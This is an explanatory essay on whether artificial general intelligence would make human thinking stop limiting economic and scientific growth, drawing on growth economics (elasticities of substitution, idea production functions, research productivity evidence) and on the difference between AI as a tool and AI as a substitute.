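# Will artificial general intelligence replace human thinking as the limit on scientific and economic progress?

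## The argument and the terms it uses

Economists describe production as turning inputs into output. A car factory uses machines, steel, electricity and workers' hours. A laboratory uses instruments, materials, researchers' time and the results of earlier research. Much of the work in both places is cognitive labour, which includes posing questions, designing, calculating, judging and writing, whether people or machines do it. Until recently people did almost all of it, so a society that wanted more had to raise and educate more people, which takes decades.

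Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as skilled people. Some forecasters argue that with AGI, progress would no longer depend on human thinking, because many copies of a trained system could do the thinking instead. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could design better machines.

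Whether the argument is right matters a great deal for economic growth. The Stanford economist Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) quote much higher forecasts from people close to the AI industry: 10 to 15 per cent a year from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and 30 per cent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, so they disagree with the forecasters almost entirely about economics.

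### Four premises and a conclusion

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Skilled thinking is the input that most limits scientific and economic progress now.
2. AGI can do that thinking in people's place.
3. One trained system can run in many copies that work in parallel.
4. Shortages of other things (computing power, experiments, materials, time, legal permission) do not cancel the gain.

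**Conclusion:** human thinking stops being the limit on progress, and something else takes over.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Some limit always remains, and the four premises don't establish how much progress is possible before the next one takes effect. If thinking became unlimited tomorrow but a shortage of laboratory space held back progress a week later, the conclusion would be true and the world would look much as it does today. The forecasts of 10 or 30 per cent growth can be right only if the next limit is far off or keeps moving away as fast as progress approaches it.

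A version of the argument confined to AI research appeared in September 2026, in a paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper from a research institute on AI governance, estimates that thousands of people work on frontier AI research. Many copies of an AI system can run at once, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, which could help build better AI systems. According to the paper, preliminary evidence suggests that this loop could overcome frictions such as diminishing returns and tasks that resist automation, and could compress years of AI progress into months. The paper presents this only as a possibility. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν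 από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), its authors acknowledge that hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns to research could slow or block the process. All three doubts concern the later premises of the argument, and nobody in this exchange disputes that software is easy to copy.

### Two definitions of AGI

Economists do not all define AGI the same way. In a review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) define it as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A system could meet this definition without being able to do physical work such as laying a pipe.

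In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) defines AGI more broadly, as the point when computers can do all economically valuable work. He assumes that computers can control machines to do physical work. He assigns each kind of work a number, the amount of computing needed to replicate one unit of a person's work. The number is infinite if nobody knows how to replicate the work with any amount of computing, and AGI arrives when every number is finite. In *Discussion*, a comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) commend the choice to define AGI in economic terms because it permits a rigorous discussion of the effects.

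The choice of definition affects what the fourth premise must establish. Under the narrow definition, people still do the building, nursing, repairing and hauling when AGI arrives, and any of these could become the next limit. Under the wide one, machines can do those jobs too, and in Restrepo's model growth ends up tied to the supply of computing power. The argument about thinking needs only the narrow definition. But a forecaster who uses that definition to predict explosive growth of the whole economy needs to explain how machines come to do the physical work, for instance through faster research on robots.

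Neither definition mentions price. Restrepo acknowledges that a finite number can still be huge, in which case it may be cheaper to have a person do the job. So AGI could exist, by his definition, while its thinking cost more than a professor's. The argument therefore needs a separate premise about copies, and the cost of a copy matters as much as its ability.

A further doubt concerns the word "all". Cognitive labour is many kinds of work, and AI could become superb at just a few of them. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, compares this to a nation that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to live by selling mathematical advice. The nation would stay poor, because the world wants only so much mathematical advice and the skill helps too little in other trades. On this view, whether AI that excels at mathematics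 and code is close to AGI depends on whether intelligence consists of a few general ways of learning or a large library of particular skills. Hanson bets that clever people mostly have better brain hardware, not a special set of general tricks. If he is right, each further field of work needs its own development effort, and premise 2 comes true one field at a time.

### Compute, copies and productivity

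Compute is computing power, measured in operations or in chips and their running time. Developers use training compute to produce a model, inference compute to run it, and experimental compute to test ideas in AI research, apart from the final training run. A copy is one running instance of a trained model working on its own task. A model needs to be trained only once to run any number of copies, but each copy uses inference compute for as long as it runs.

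*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats each kind of compute separately because each can become scarce independently of the others. It also includes human labour as a possible shortage, in case AI agents can help with only some parts of research. A laboratory might have enough inference compute to run a million automated researchers but only enough experimental compute to test the ideas of a few hundred. How useful the others would be depends on how well reasoning can substitute for experiments.

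Productivity growth also has two common meanings. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, which rises when workers get more machines or better methods. Total factor productivity growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income, so it excludes the effect of adding machines. Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that total factor productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. Claims that AI will raise "productivity" can refer to either measure, and a boom in data-centre building could raise labour productivity without any improvement in methods.

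### What makes an input the limiting one

The limiting input is the one whose shortage holds output back most. More exactly, it is the input that raises output most when it increases by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If doubling every input doubles output, the separate effects of raising each input by 1 per cent add up to a 1 per cent rise in output, so the closer one input's effect is to 1 per cent, the smaller the combined effect of the others.

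Nobody can raise one input across a whole economy and measure how output responds, but prices offer a way to estimate it. In competitive markets, firms pay for each unit of an input roughly what one more unit would add to output, so the input's share of total costs roughly equals the percentage by which output would rise with 1 per cent more of it. Jones and Tonetti use this assumption to estimate responses from the national accounts. Labour receives about two thirds of American GDP, and software accounts for about 2 per cent. By this measure, 1 per cent more labour would raise output by about 0.67 per cent, and 1 per cent more software would raise it by about 0.02 per cent.

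An input's share of costs describes the effect of small changes from today's position, and it is misleading about what would happen without the input. Electricity is a small part of a hospital's budget, but the hospital closes if the supply fails. Restrepo therefore uses a long-run definition, in which a kind of work is a "bottleneck" if output cannot grow for ever unless the amount of that work also grows for ever or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. He suggests that energy production, logistics and scientific progress may be bottlenecks, while an economy could grow without increasing the amount of work in the arts and hospitality.

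Jones and Tonetti prefer the term "weak link" for an essential task that caps output however well the other tasks go. Jones's examples include the space shuttle *Challenger*, which a faulty rubber seal destroyed in 1986, and the supply chains that broke during the Covid pandemic. An economy can contain thousands of weak links while only a few of them limit output at any one time. It is close to obvious that thinking is a weak link. Premise 1 is the stronger claim that thinking is among the few that limit output now.

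### Elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, here written *e*, to measure how much one input can make up for a shortage of another. When the price of one input falls by 1 per cent relative to another, firms use more of it, and *e* is the percentage by which its quantity rises relative to the other's.

Two inputs are complements when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. If lorries became nearly free, for example, a haulage firm would buy a few spares and then stop, because it would have no one to drive them, and its spending on lorries would shrink as a share of its costs. Inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1. If gas gets cheaper, households with a choice of heating switch to it from electricity, and spending on gas rises as a share of the heating bill. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the changes in price and quantity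 offset each other, so the share of spending stays the same, as with a family that spends a tenth of its income on restaurants whatever a meal costs.

The standard formula with a constant elasticity combines two inputs X and Z into output Y:

Y = [a·X^r + (1 − a)·Z^r]^(1/r), where r = (e − 1)/e

The weight *a* sets the importance of X. When e = 1, the formula becomes a product of powers, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function.

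*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an occupation that produces reports using software and analysts' hours, with equal weights and 10 units of each. With these amounts, output is 10 whatever the elasticity of substitution. If software increases while analysts' hours stay at 10, output depends on the elasticity.

| Software | Reports at e = 0.5 | Reports at e = 1 | Reports at e = 5 |
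|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 units | 13.3 | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 units | 19.8 | 100 | 434 |
| Unlimited | 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The three columns differ little when software only doubles. Someone who watched a firm go from 10 units of software to 20 would have trouble telling which column described the firm, and their forecast for 1,000 units could be wrong by a factor of twenty. Forecasts about AGI have a similar problem because they extrapolate from modest increases in cheap thinking to enormous ones.

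The columns also differ in whether production can continue without one of its inputs, which is possible only when e is above 1. If all the analysts leave, output falls to zero at e = 0.5 and e = 1, however much software there is. At e = 5, the original 10 units of software still produce about 4 reports.

Most estimates of *e* for the economy are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of many studies with a mean of 0.3 for capital and labour, and newer work with values between 0.4 and 0.7. They also note that although the quantity of computing has grown enormously since 2000, the share of income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent to 3.0 per cent. A falling share for an input that keeps getting cheaper indicates an elasticity below 1.

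There is a case for a higher value. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sets the elasticity between capital and effective labour at exactly 1, because the division of income between them has been fairly stable over the long run and because this simplifies the mathematics. Jones and Tonetti would reply that the division can look stable when two effects offset each other, with better machines pushing capital's share down and the spread of machines to new tasks pushing it up. Their reading fits the computer figures better, but it depends on knowing how many tasks machines have taken over. They estimated this by putting queries to an AI research tool, and they themselves call the measurement "heroic".

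### What an unlimited input is worth

The formula gives a direct answer to the question of how much richer the world would be if one input became unlimited. Let *s* be the input's present share of costs. In the formula, the X term then makes up a fraction *s* of Y^r, and the Z term makes up the remaining 1 − s. If *e* is below 1, the exponent *r* is negative, so X^r shrinks to zero as X grows without end. Only the Z term survives, and Y^r falls to 1 − s times its old value. Taking the root gives the factor by which output rises:

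new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−e/(1 − e))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software. With s = 0.02 and e = 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the factor is 1/0.98, so unlimited software would make the economy about 2 per cent richer, which is one year of ordinary American growth. They then suppose that AI takes over all cognitive tasks, which they put at half of labour's two-thirds share of GDP, or one third of GDP. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, the gain is about 19 per cent (their paper gives 18).

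An input that accounts for half of all costs would double output at e = 0.5. At e = 0.8, the exponent is −4, and the same input would multiply output by 16.

| Elasticity *e* | Software (2% of costs) | Cognitive tasks (one third) | Half of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 5.1 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 | 512 |

At 2 per cent annual growth, output doubles in 35 years and rises sixteenfold in 140, so raising the elasticity of substitution from 0.5 to 0.8 is worth about a century of growth. Published estimates of the elasticity range from 0.3 to 0.7, which puts the gain in output from unlimited cognitive labour between 19 per cent and about 160 per cent. At an elasticity of 1 or more, the gain has no upper limit.

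These figures are probably too low as forecasts, because the calculation holds everything except the unlimited input fixed. It leaves out the people who used to do the cognitive work, although in practice many would move to the remaining tasks. It also treats the gain as a single step, ignoring the possibility that unlimited thinking produces inventions that make the other inputs more plentiful. Jones and Tonetti present the formula as a warm-up for a model that includes this feedback. The formula does isolate well how much the other inputs hold back the gain, which is the subject of premise 4.

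In these terms, the premise that thinking limits progress now means that its share *s* is large, in research or in the economy as a whole, though the two shares may differ. The premise that AGI can replace thinkers is a claim about an elasticity, but a different one from the *e* in the table. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) separates the two elasticities by modeling production in two layers. In the inner layer, human and AI thinking combine into a single cognitive input. They start as complements, with people using AI as a tool, and become substitutes as AI learns to do every essential task alone. In the outer layer, the cognitive input combines with physical capital, and the elasticity between them stays below 1 throughout.

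So AI could replace every human thinker and the economy could still be short of machines. Much of the argument about AGI confuses the two layers. One side cites a system that does a mathematician's work unaided, which is evidence about the inner elasticity. The other replies that the economy has hardly changed, which is mostly evidence about the outer elasticity.

The outer elasticity can also change over time. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for an economy in which the division of tasks between people and machines is fixed. Once firms can reassign tasks, the elasticity between capital and labour is higher. A laboratory that receives a thousand automated chemists has no more fume cupboards at first. Over ten years, it can redesign its experiments around the chemists, replace some physical tests with simulations and build robots to do the others, so the elasticity over that period may be well above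 what an economist would measure in the first month.

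## Whether human thinking is the limiting input now

Thinking is one of several large inputs to the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti assume it accounts for about a third of American GDP. Physical labour has a similar share, as do capital and natural resources combined. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources alone below 5 per cent.

Trammell and Korinek give a reason to think labour is scarcer than capital. As an economy grows, it saves more and builds more machines, but it doesn't produce more workers. Inventors therefore gain most from technology that makes each worker more productive, and in developed countries that sort of technology has improved by about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution. Labour here includes bricklayers as well as engineers, so this only partly supports premise 1. But the inventions come from research, where thinking is most plausibly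 the limiting input.

### How new ideas depend on researchers

Most economists who study this start from the idea production function, a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

new ideas per year = c · A^φ · R^λ

Here A is the stock of ideas already found, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. Economists usually measure A by productivity, so 1 per cent more ideas means 1 per cent more output from the same workers and machines. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate or obstruct each other's work, and 1 if they don't.

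The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier, as calculus helped physics. If φ is negative, they make new ones harder because the easy finds have been used up, which economists call "fishing out".

It might seem that any positive φ would let growth continue by itself, but growth is a matter of proportions. Dividing both sides by A, with λ at 1, gives:

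growth rate of ideas = c · A^(φ − 1) · R

When φ is below 1, the exponent φ − 1 is negative, so the growth rate falls as ideas accumulate unless R rises. Suppose φ is 0.5 and the stock of ideas quadruples. Each researcher now finds twice as many ideas a year, but the stock is four times as big, so it grows at half the old rate. Restoring the old rate takes twice as many researchers.

A country can find the extra researchers for some time by moving people into research. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, as Ekerdt and Wu (2024) show in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. That share has to level off somewhere, and from then on the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population. Growth settles at a rate that depends on both:

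long-run growth rate = λ · population growth / (1 − φ)

If the population stops growing, discoveries continue but the growth rate falls towards zero. The strength of this constraint depends on φ (these figures again assume λ = 1).

| φ | Researchers needed each time ideas double | Long-run growth if population grows 1% a year | Eventual gain in ideas from doubling researchers once |
|---|---|---|---|
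| −2 | 8 times as many | 0.33% | 1.3 times |
| −0.8 | 3.5 times | 0.56% | 1.5 times |
| 0 | 2 times | 1% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2% | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 5% | 32 times |

The last column is the most relevant to AGI, because copies of a trained system would suddenly add to R. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate at first. The boost fades as ideas accumulate, but the stock of ideas stays permanently larger than it would have been. A thousand times as many researchers would eventually multiply the stock of ideas by ten if φ is −2 and by a million if φ is 0.5. If the number of copies kept growing with the supply of chips, population would no longer determine how fast ideas grow.

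So a lot depends on φ, and economists disagree widely about its value. The published estimates that Ekerdt and Wu list range from −19 to 0.88, with several near −2.

### The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* defines research productivity as the growth rate of whatever a field is trying to improve, divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. A company that spends $20 million a year on research when such a worker earns $100,000 has 200 effective researchers, even if it employs only 80 and spends the rest of the money on equipment.

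Bloom and colleagues' leading example is Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In farming, they compared seed research with the growth of crop yields, and in medicine, they compared research with new drugs and the years of life saved from diseases such as cancer. In both fields, they found that a unit of research effort produced less improvement than it used to. The same is true of the American economy as a whole, where effective research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has been flat or falling. The blog Nintil points to a follow-up by other economists who applied the method outside the United States and also found that research was producing less improvement per unit of effort.

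Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on a draft of the paper, objects to treating exponential growth as normal. After about 25 doublings, chips were some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first did. In Jones's formula, an 18-fold rise in researchers over 25 doublings means 12 per cent more researchers per doubling, or a φ of about 0.8. Measured in transistors per square millimetre, each chip researcher adds vastly more than one did in 1971. The objection to the word "harder" is fair, but it does little to change growth forecasts, because 2 per cent a year is a proportional rate, as are the 10 and 30 per cent that the optimists expect.

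Estimates of φ are lower for the whole economy than for chips. The number of American researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017 while productivity growth stayed about the same, and from this Ekerdt and Wu calculate a φ of −0.8 before any correction for researchers' ability. Part of the gap between chips and the economy comes from the units, since making chips a million times as dense doesn't make people a million times as rich. Both estimates are below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also concludes that φ is below 1, based on Bloom and colleagues' results for industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and notes that a value above 1 would let technology accelerate without additional researchers.

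### What counts as an idea

These estimates mostly use total factor productivity to measure ideas, but productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to discovery. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) cite an estimate that about half of American productivity growth between 1997 and 2015 came from sales shifting towards firms with high mark-ups. They count patent applications instead, and by this measure researchers became more productive, with applications per researcher rising by about 1.1 per cent a year between 1968 and 2019. But it took more researchers to increase the stock of patents by the same percentage, since the ratio of new applications to patents in force rose by 0.8 per cent a year while the number of researchers rose by 2.1 per cent. When Growiec and colleagues used productivity instead of patents, they too found that output per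 researcher fell.

Patents are also an imperfect measure, most obviously because firms may have become more willing to file them. Growiec and colleagues accept that average patent quality may have dropped, but they got similar results when they repeated their estimates with patents that later inventors cited heavily.

Data on individual firms support the same conclusion. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that American firms now get more patents from each unit of research input, and that patenting is associated with faster productivity growth about as reliably as it was four decades ago. The decline in firms' growth has come from the part that patents don't explain. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) argue in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that the return to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. They measure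 the return in productivity, so their result can't come from using patents as the measure.

Some evidence on the other side uses neither measure. Before the 1970s, about 90 per cent of Nobel prizes in science went to work from the previous twenty years, but by 2015 nearer 50 per cent did, according to Clancy's *Science is getting harder*. That may mean that recent discoveries are less impressive. But deserving work would wait longer for a prize even if quality had held up, because the committees award a fixed number of prizes each year to a growing body of science.

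I think the firm studies are the most informative of these, and they make premise 1 look more plausible than the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper would suggest. If an input is scarce, we would expect a high and rising return on it. But research spending pays for laboratories as well as people, so a high return on it doesn't show which of the two is scarce.

### Limits on the supply of researchers

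Training people takes a long time, and it is taking longer. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) argued that each generation has more to learn than the last before it can add anything new, which he called the burden of knowledge. Researchers can respond by studying for longer, or by specialising more narrowly and working in bigger teams. In patent records, he found inventors doing all of these. Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023) found that the quality of biomedical scientists' research declines over their careers, so a scientist who reaches the frontier at 35 instead of 28 may have spent some of their best years on coursework.

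Able researchers are also in limited supply. Ekerdt and Wu argue that the people best suited to research tend to enter it first, so a profession that expands quickly has to recruit less able people. They infer ability from earnings. In an American survey that follows graduates over time, people who left research had earned less than colleagues who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than the average researcher.

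In a draft of May 2024, Ekerdt and Wu estimated that average researcher ability had fallen by about 60 per cent since 1960, and in November they revised the figure to 49 per cent. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, quotes a version with a range of 37 to 53 per cent. The estimates depend on an assumed distribution of ability, so their direction is more reliable than their size. If the fall was 49 per cent, the sixfold rise in the number of researchers amounts to about a threefold rise in effective research labour. This correction makes calculated long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which implies a φ near zero instead of −0.8.

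Patent records offer a partial check. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu find that, after adjusting for differences between years, inventors who first patented in the 2010s had over 40 per cent fewer citations to their early patents than those who first patented in the 1980s. They concede that the burden of knowledge could explain some of this gap, since less experienced inventors are hard to distinguish from less able ones in the data.

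It matters little for premise 1 which explanation is right, because in both cases a society can't get twice the thinking by hiring twice the people. Smith adds that low birth rates shrink the pool further. He expects AI to remove the constraint, because more chips would mean more researchers and a trained system can learn a field's literature far faster than a student can. He allows that some essential conceptual work may still need people for a long time.

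### Scarce people or scarce equipment

Researchers are the only input in Jones's formula besides past ideas, so anyone who uses it assumes that they set the pace of progress. But the record of the past sixty years, with many more researchers and no faster progress, would look the same if equipment had been scarce and the added researchers had spent much of their time waiting for the same telescopes. It would also look the same if accessible discoveries were running out.

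Telling these readings apart requires cases in which only one input changes. If people are scarce, losing staff should slow research more than losing equipment, and extra funding should go largely into higher salaries as laboratories compete for the same few candidates. If equipment is scarce, new instruments should speed up existing teams, while new staff without instruments should achieve little. If ideas are running out, adding staff or equipment should help little.

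Statistical estimates give a partial answer. Growiec and colleagues added the stock of research equipment to the formula and found an elasticity of substitution between equipment and researchers of 0.7 to 0.8, so the two are complements. The stock of equipment grew by 3.4 per cent a year and the number of researchers by 2.1 per cent. They also estimate that researchers became about 1 per cent more productive each year, while the productivity of equipment rose and fell in waves. After adjusting for these changes in productivity, they conclude that effective research labour grew faster than effective equipment, and that equipment is the scarce input.

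*The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, also supports the view that researchers and equipment are complements. It attributes at least 77 per cent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labour. This is closer to evidence that researchers are the limit than that equipment is, because the calculation credits each input for how much it grew, and when complements grow at different speeds, the slower one increasingly holds back the other. Here the research workforce grew more slowly. Both studies therefore support the view that people and equipment need each other. Their different conclusions about which is in short supply depend on how much more effective an hour of a researcher's time has become, which nobody observes directly.

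A few historical events allow cleaner tests. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares two shocks to German science, the Nazi government's dismissal of mostly Jewish scientists and the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 per cent of its facilities cut output by about a quarter as much, 0.05 standard deviations. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the loss of scientists lowered their output in the long run.

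However, science in the 1930s relied less on expensive equipment than it does now. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) summarises a study of more recent explosions, fires and floods at research institutions, in which scientists who lost specialised equipment suffered a substantial and lasting drop in output. The two results are compatible if the harm from a loss depends on how hard the lost thing is to replace, since professors and custom-built apparatus take years to replace and ordinary buildings don't.

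Together, these findings make it likely that skilled thinking is one of the few inputs that limit research now, and unlikely that it is the only one. However, both natural experiments measure what happens when a laboratory loses something, while the argument about AGI concerns adding far more thinkers than there are now. When inputs are complements, losing 10 per cent of one can cut output sharply even where adding 1,000 per cent would raise it only a little. Studies of research grants do measure additions, but a grant usually pays for staff and instruments at once, so these studies can't easily separate the two effects. A better test would give some laboratories more people and others more equipment, at equal cost, and compare what they discover.

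## AI as a tool and AI as a substitute

If skilled thinking is one of the few inputs that limit research, AI can ease the shortage by making each researcher more productive or by doing research itself. Premise 2 needs the latter. Economists compare the two through effective labour, the number of unaided people who would get the same work done. If H people work in a field, then:

effective labour with a tool = a × H

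effective labour with a substitute = H + N

Here *a* is the factor by which the tool multiplies each person's output, and N is the number of people whose work the AI does by itself. N grows with compute and does not depend on how many people there are.

In a field with 1,000 researchers, a tool that doubles everyone's productivity gives the field the equivalent of 2,000 researchers. So does a substitute that does the work of 1,000 researchers (N = 1,000). You couldn't tell from that year's discoveries alone which one the field was using, but the two give different results when the inputs change.

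| Change | Tool (*a* = 2) | Substitute (N = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Twice as many researchers | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Twice as much compute | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| No researchers | 0 | 1,000 |

The third row assumes that the researchers already had all the computing they could use. With a fixed *a*, research effort grows only as fast as the number of researchers, so population still sets the long-run growth of ideas in Jones's formula. If *a* also grows, the growth rate of a × H is the sum of their growth rates, so a tool that kept improving fast enough would also free research from its dependence on population growth. Whether a tool could do this depends on how far *a* can rise.

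### The two traditions

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) described a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. He had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. In one case he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. He spent several hours converting the data into comparable form, then saw the answer within seconds.

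A log like this gives a rough value for *a*. Suppose a machine takes over a share *m* of the work and does it instantly, and the person spends the whole day on the rest. If every project needs the same mix of tasks, then:

a = 1 / (1 − m)

At Licklider's 85 per cent, *a* is about 6.7, so 1,000 researchers could do the work of 6,700. The 85 per cent comes from his log of his own work, which he admitted was weak evidence.

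The engineer Douglas Engelbart had greater ambitions for tools. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he treated a person and their language, equipment, methods and training as one system, and proposed to improve all of it. He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen while a computer "clerk" drew the views and worked out when sunlight reflected from a window would dazzle drivers. Engelbart doubted that intelligence limits what a person can achieve intellectually. He expected tools and methods to keep improving, with gains comparable to those in personal travel since the horse and the sailing boat, and he wanted to use each gain to help produce the next. In the notation above, he expected *a* to keep rising and to contribute to its own growth. If he was right, research may need better ways to use minds more than it needs more minds.

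The other tradition begins with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, including the design of machines. A machine that surpassed people at everything except designing machines would still need people to design its successor. In the full passage, which a book on Bookmate reproduces, Good expects an "intelligence explosion" and calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

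Licklider and Good disagreed less than it might seem, because Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. Until then, he expected people and computers to think in partnership for perhaps 15 years, though he allowed that it could be 10 or 500.

### Wages and power

In the tool formula, an extra person adds *a* to effective labour, so better tools make each person more valuable to an employer. In the substitute formula, an extra person adds 1, however many copies of the AI are running. An employer who can run a copy for $20,000 a year has little reason to pay a person more than that for the same work.

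In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) warns that using AI as a substitute for people could leave them trapped. People whose work nobody needs can't bargain for a share of what the machines produce, so they depend on whoever controls the machines and have no means of changing their position. Brynjolfsson thinks this could affect politics as well as pay. Power has stayed dispersed because useful knowledge has mostly been in people's heads, where nobody else can own it, but a company can own knowledge once it is in a machine.

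He argues that technology has mostly worked as a tool over the past two centuries, citing a more than tenfold rise in median wages since 1820. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but demand for flights grew so much that airlines hired more pilots. He cautions that newer technologies may not follow this pattern, and that engineers, managers and policymakers all have reasons to prefer automation even where a tool would create more value.

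Brynjolfsson also claims that automation creates less wealth in the long run. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines that did every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had leisure and plenty of clay pots but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods. This is a good argument against only automating the jobs that exist today, but a much weaker one against AI that can do research, because machines that could also do Daedalus's job would have gone on to invent the new goods.

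### Tasks, jobs and research processes

The same AI can be a substitute in one piece of work and a tool in a larger one. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and noticing from students' faces that they are lost. In the paper's model, human and machine work add together, as in H + N, in any task that machines can do. Only people can do the remaining tasks. The tasks are complements in producing the final output.

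A job is much harder to automate than a single task because it contains many tasks. Brynjolfsson's example is a radiologist, whose job has 27 listed tasks, including reading mammograms, comforting patients and agreeing on care plans with other doctors. When he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations, they found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations but all of the tasks in none. That result is several years old and describes much weaker systems, so AI may now be able to do every task in some occupations. But there is still a large gap between doing most of a job's tasks and doing all of them.

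A research process usually involves several jobs, from choosing a question through experiments and analysis to producing a result that other people can use. Parker Whitfill, who works on the economics of AI, writes effective research labour as a function of the number of human researchers, inference compute (which sets the number of AI copies) and training compute (which sets their quality). Once training compute is high enough for a copy to replace a researcher entirely, a laboratory can turn inference compute into researchers at a fixed rate, and effective research labour is H + N, the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies.

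Whitfill says that the right formula below that threshold is unclear. He uses the Cobb-Douglas form as an example, with the share of tasks AI can do as the exponent on AI labour. Under this formula, 1,000 people with a million AI copies amount to about 32,000 researchers if AI can do half the tasks, and about 500,000 if it can do nine tenths. More compute always raises the total, but without people the total is zero. He adds that if research includes tasks that only people can do, they will always hold back progress.

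### Hard cases

To classify a real system, it helps to ask what would happen to output if the people left, and what would happen if the compute doubled.

A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person. Korinek and Suh estimate that arithmetic requiring one operation on a basic computer probably takes the brain the equivalent of billions. Offices once paid clerks to do sums all day, and calculators replaced them in that task. A calculator is a perfect substitute for a person doing arithmetic, but it is a tool in any job that includes arithmetic, because someone has to use it and a second one on the same desk would not help.

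Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Finding one shape by experiment could take a laboratory months or years. DeepMind ran AlphaFold in bulk and published over 200 million predictions, so nobody had to ask for each one. AlphaFold therefore substitutes for people in predicting shapes, and to some extent for laboratory equipment. In drug research it is still a tool. People decide which protein matters and what to do about it, so doubling AlphaFold's compute would not double the number of drugs.

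Whether a coding agent supervised by an engineer acts as a tool or a substitute depends on how many agents the engineer supervises. Suppose each agent finishes two pieces of work a day and the engineer needs 15 minutes to check each piece. In an eight-hour day, the engineer can check 32 pieces, which is the output of 16 agents. Up to that number, each extra agent adds to output, as a substitute would. A seventeenth adds nothing unless the company hires another engineer. A company with three agents per engineer could easily mistake a tool for a substitute, because its engineers still have time to check much more work.

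In the last case, a rule requires a person to approve every result. If approval takes five minutes and the work would have taken a person a full day, *a* can reach 96. Output is zero without people, so by the formula the agent is a tool. But the formula doesn't show why the person is there. If the reviewers regularly catch serious errors, human thinking is still part of production. If they approve everything unread, dropping the rule would turn the agent into a substitute with no change in the AI. The limit is then permission, which belongs under premise 4.

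### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

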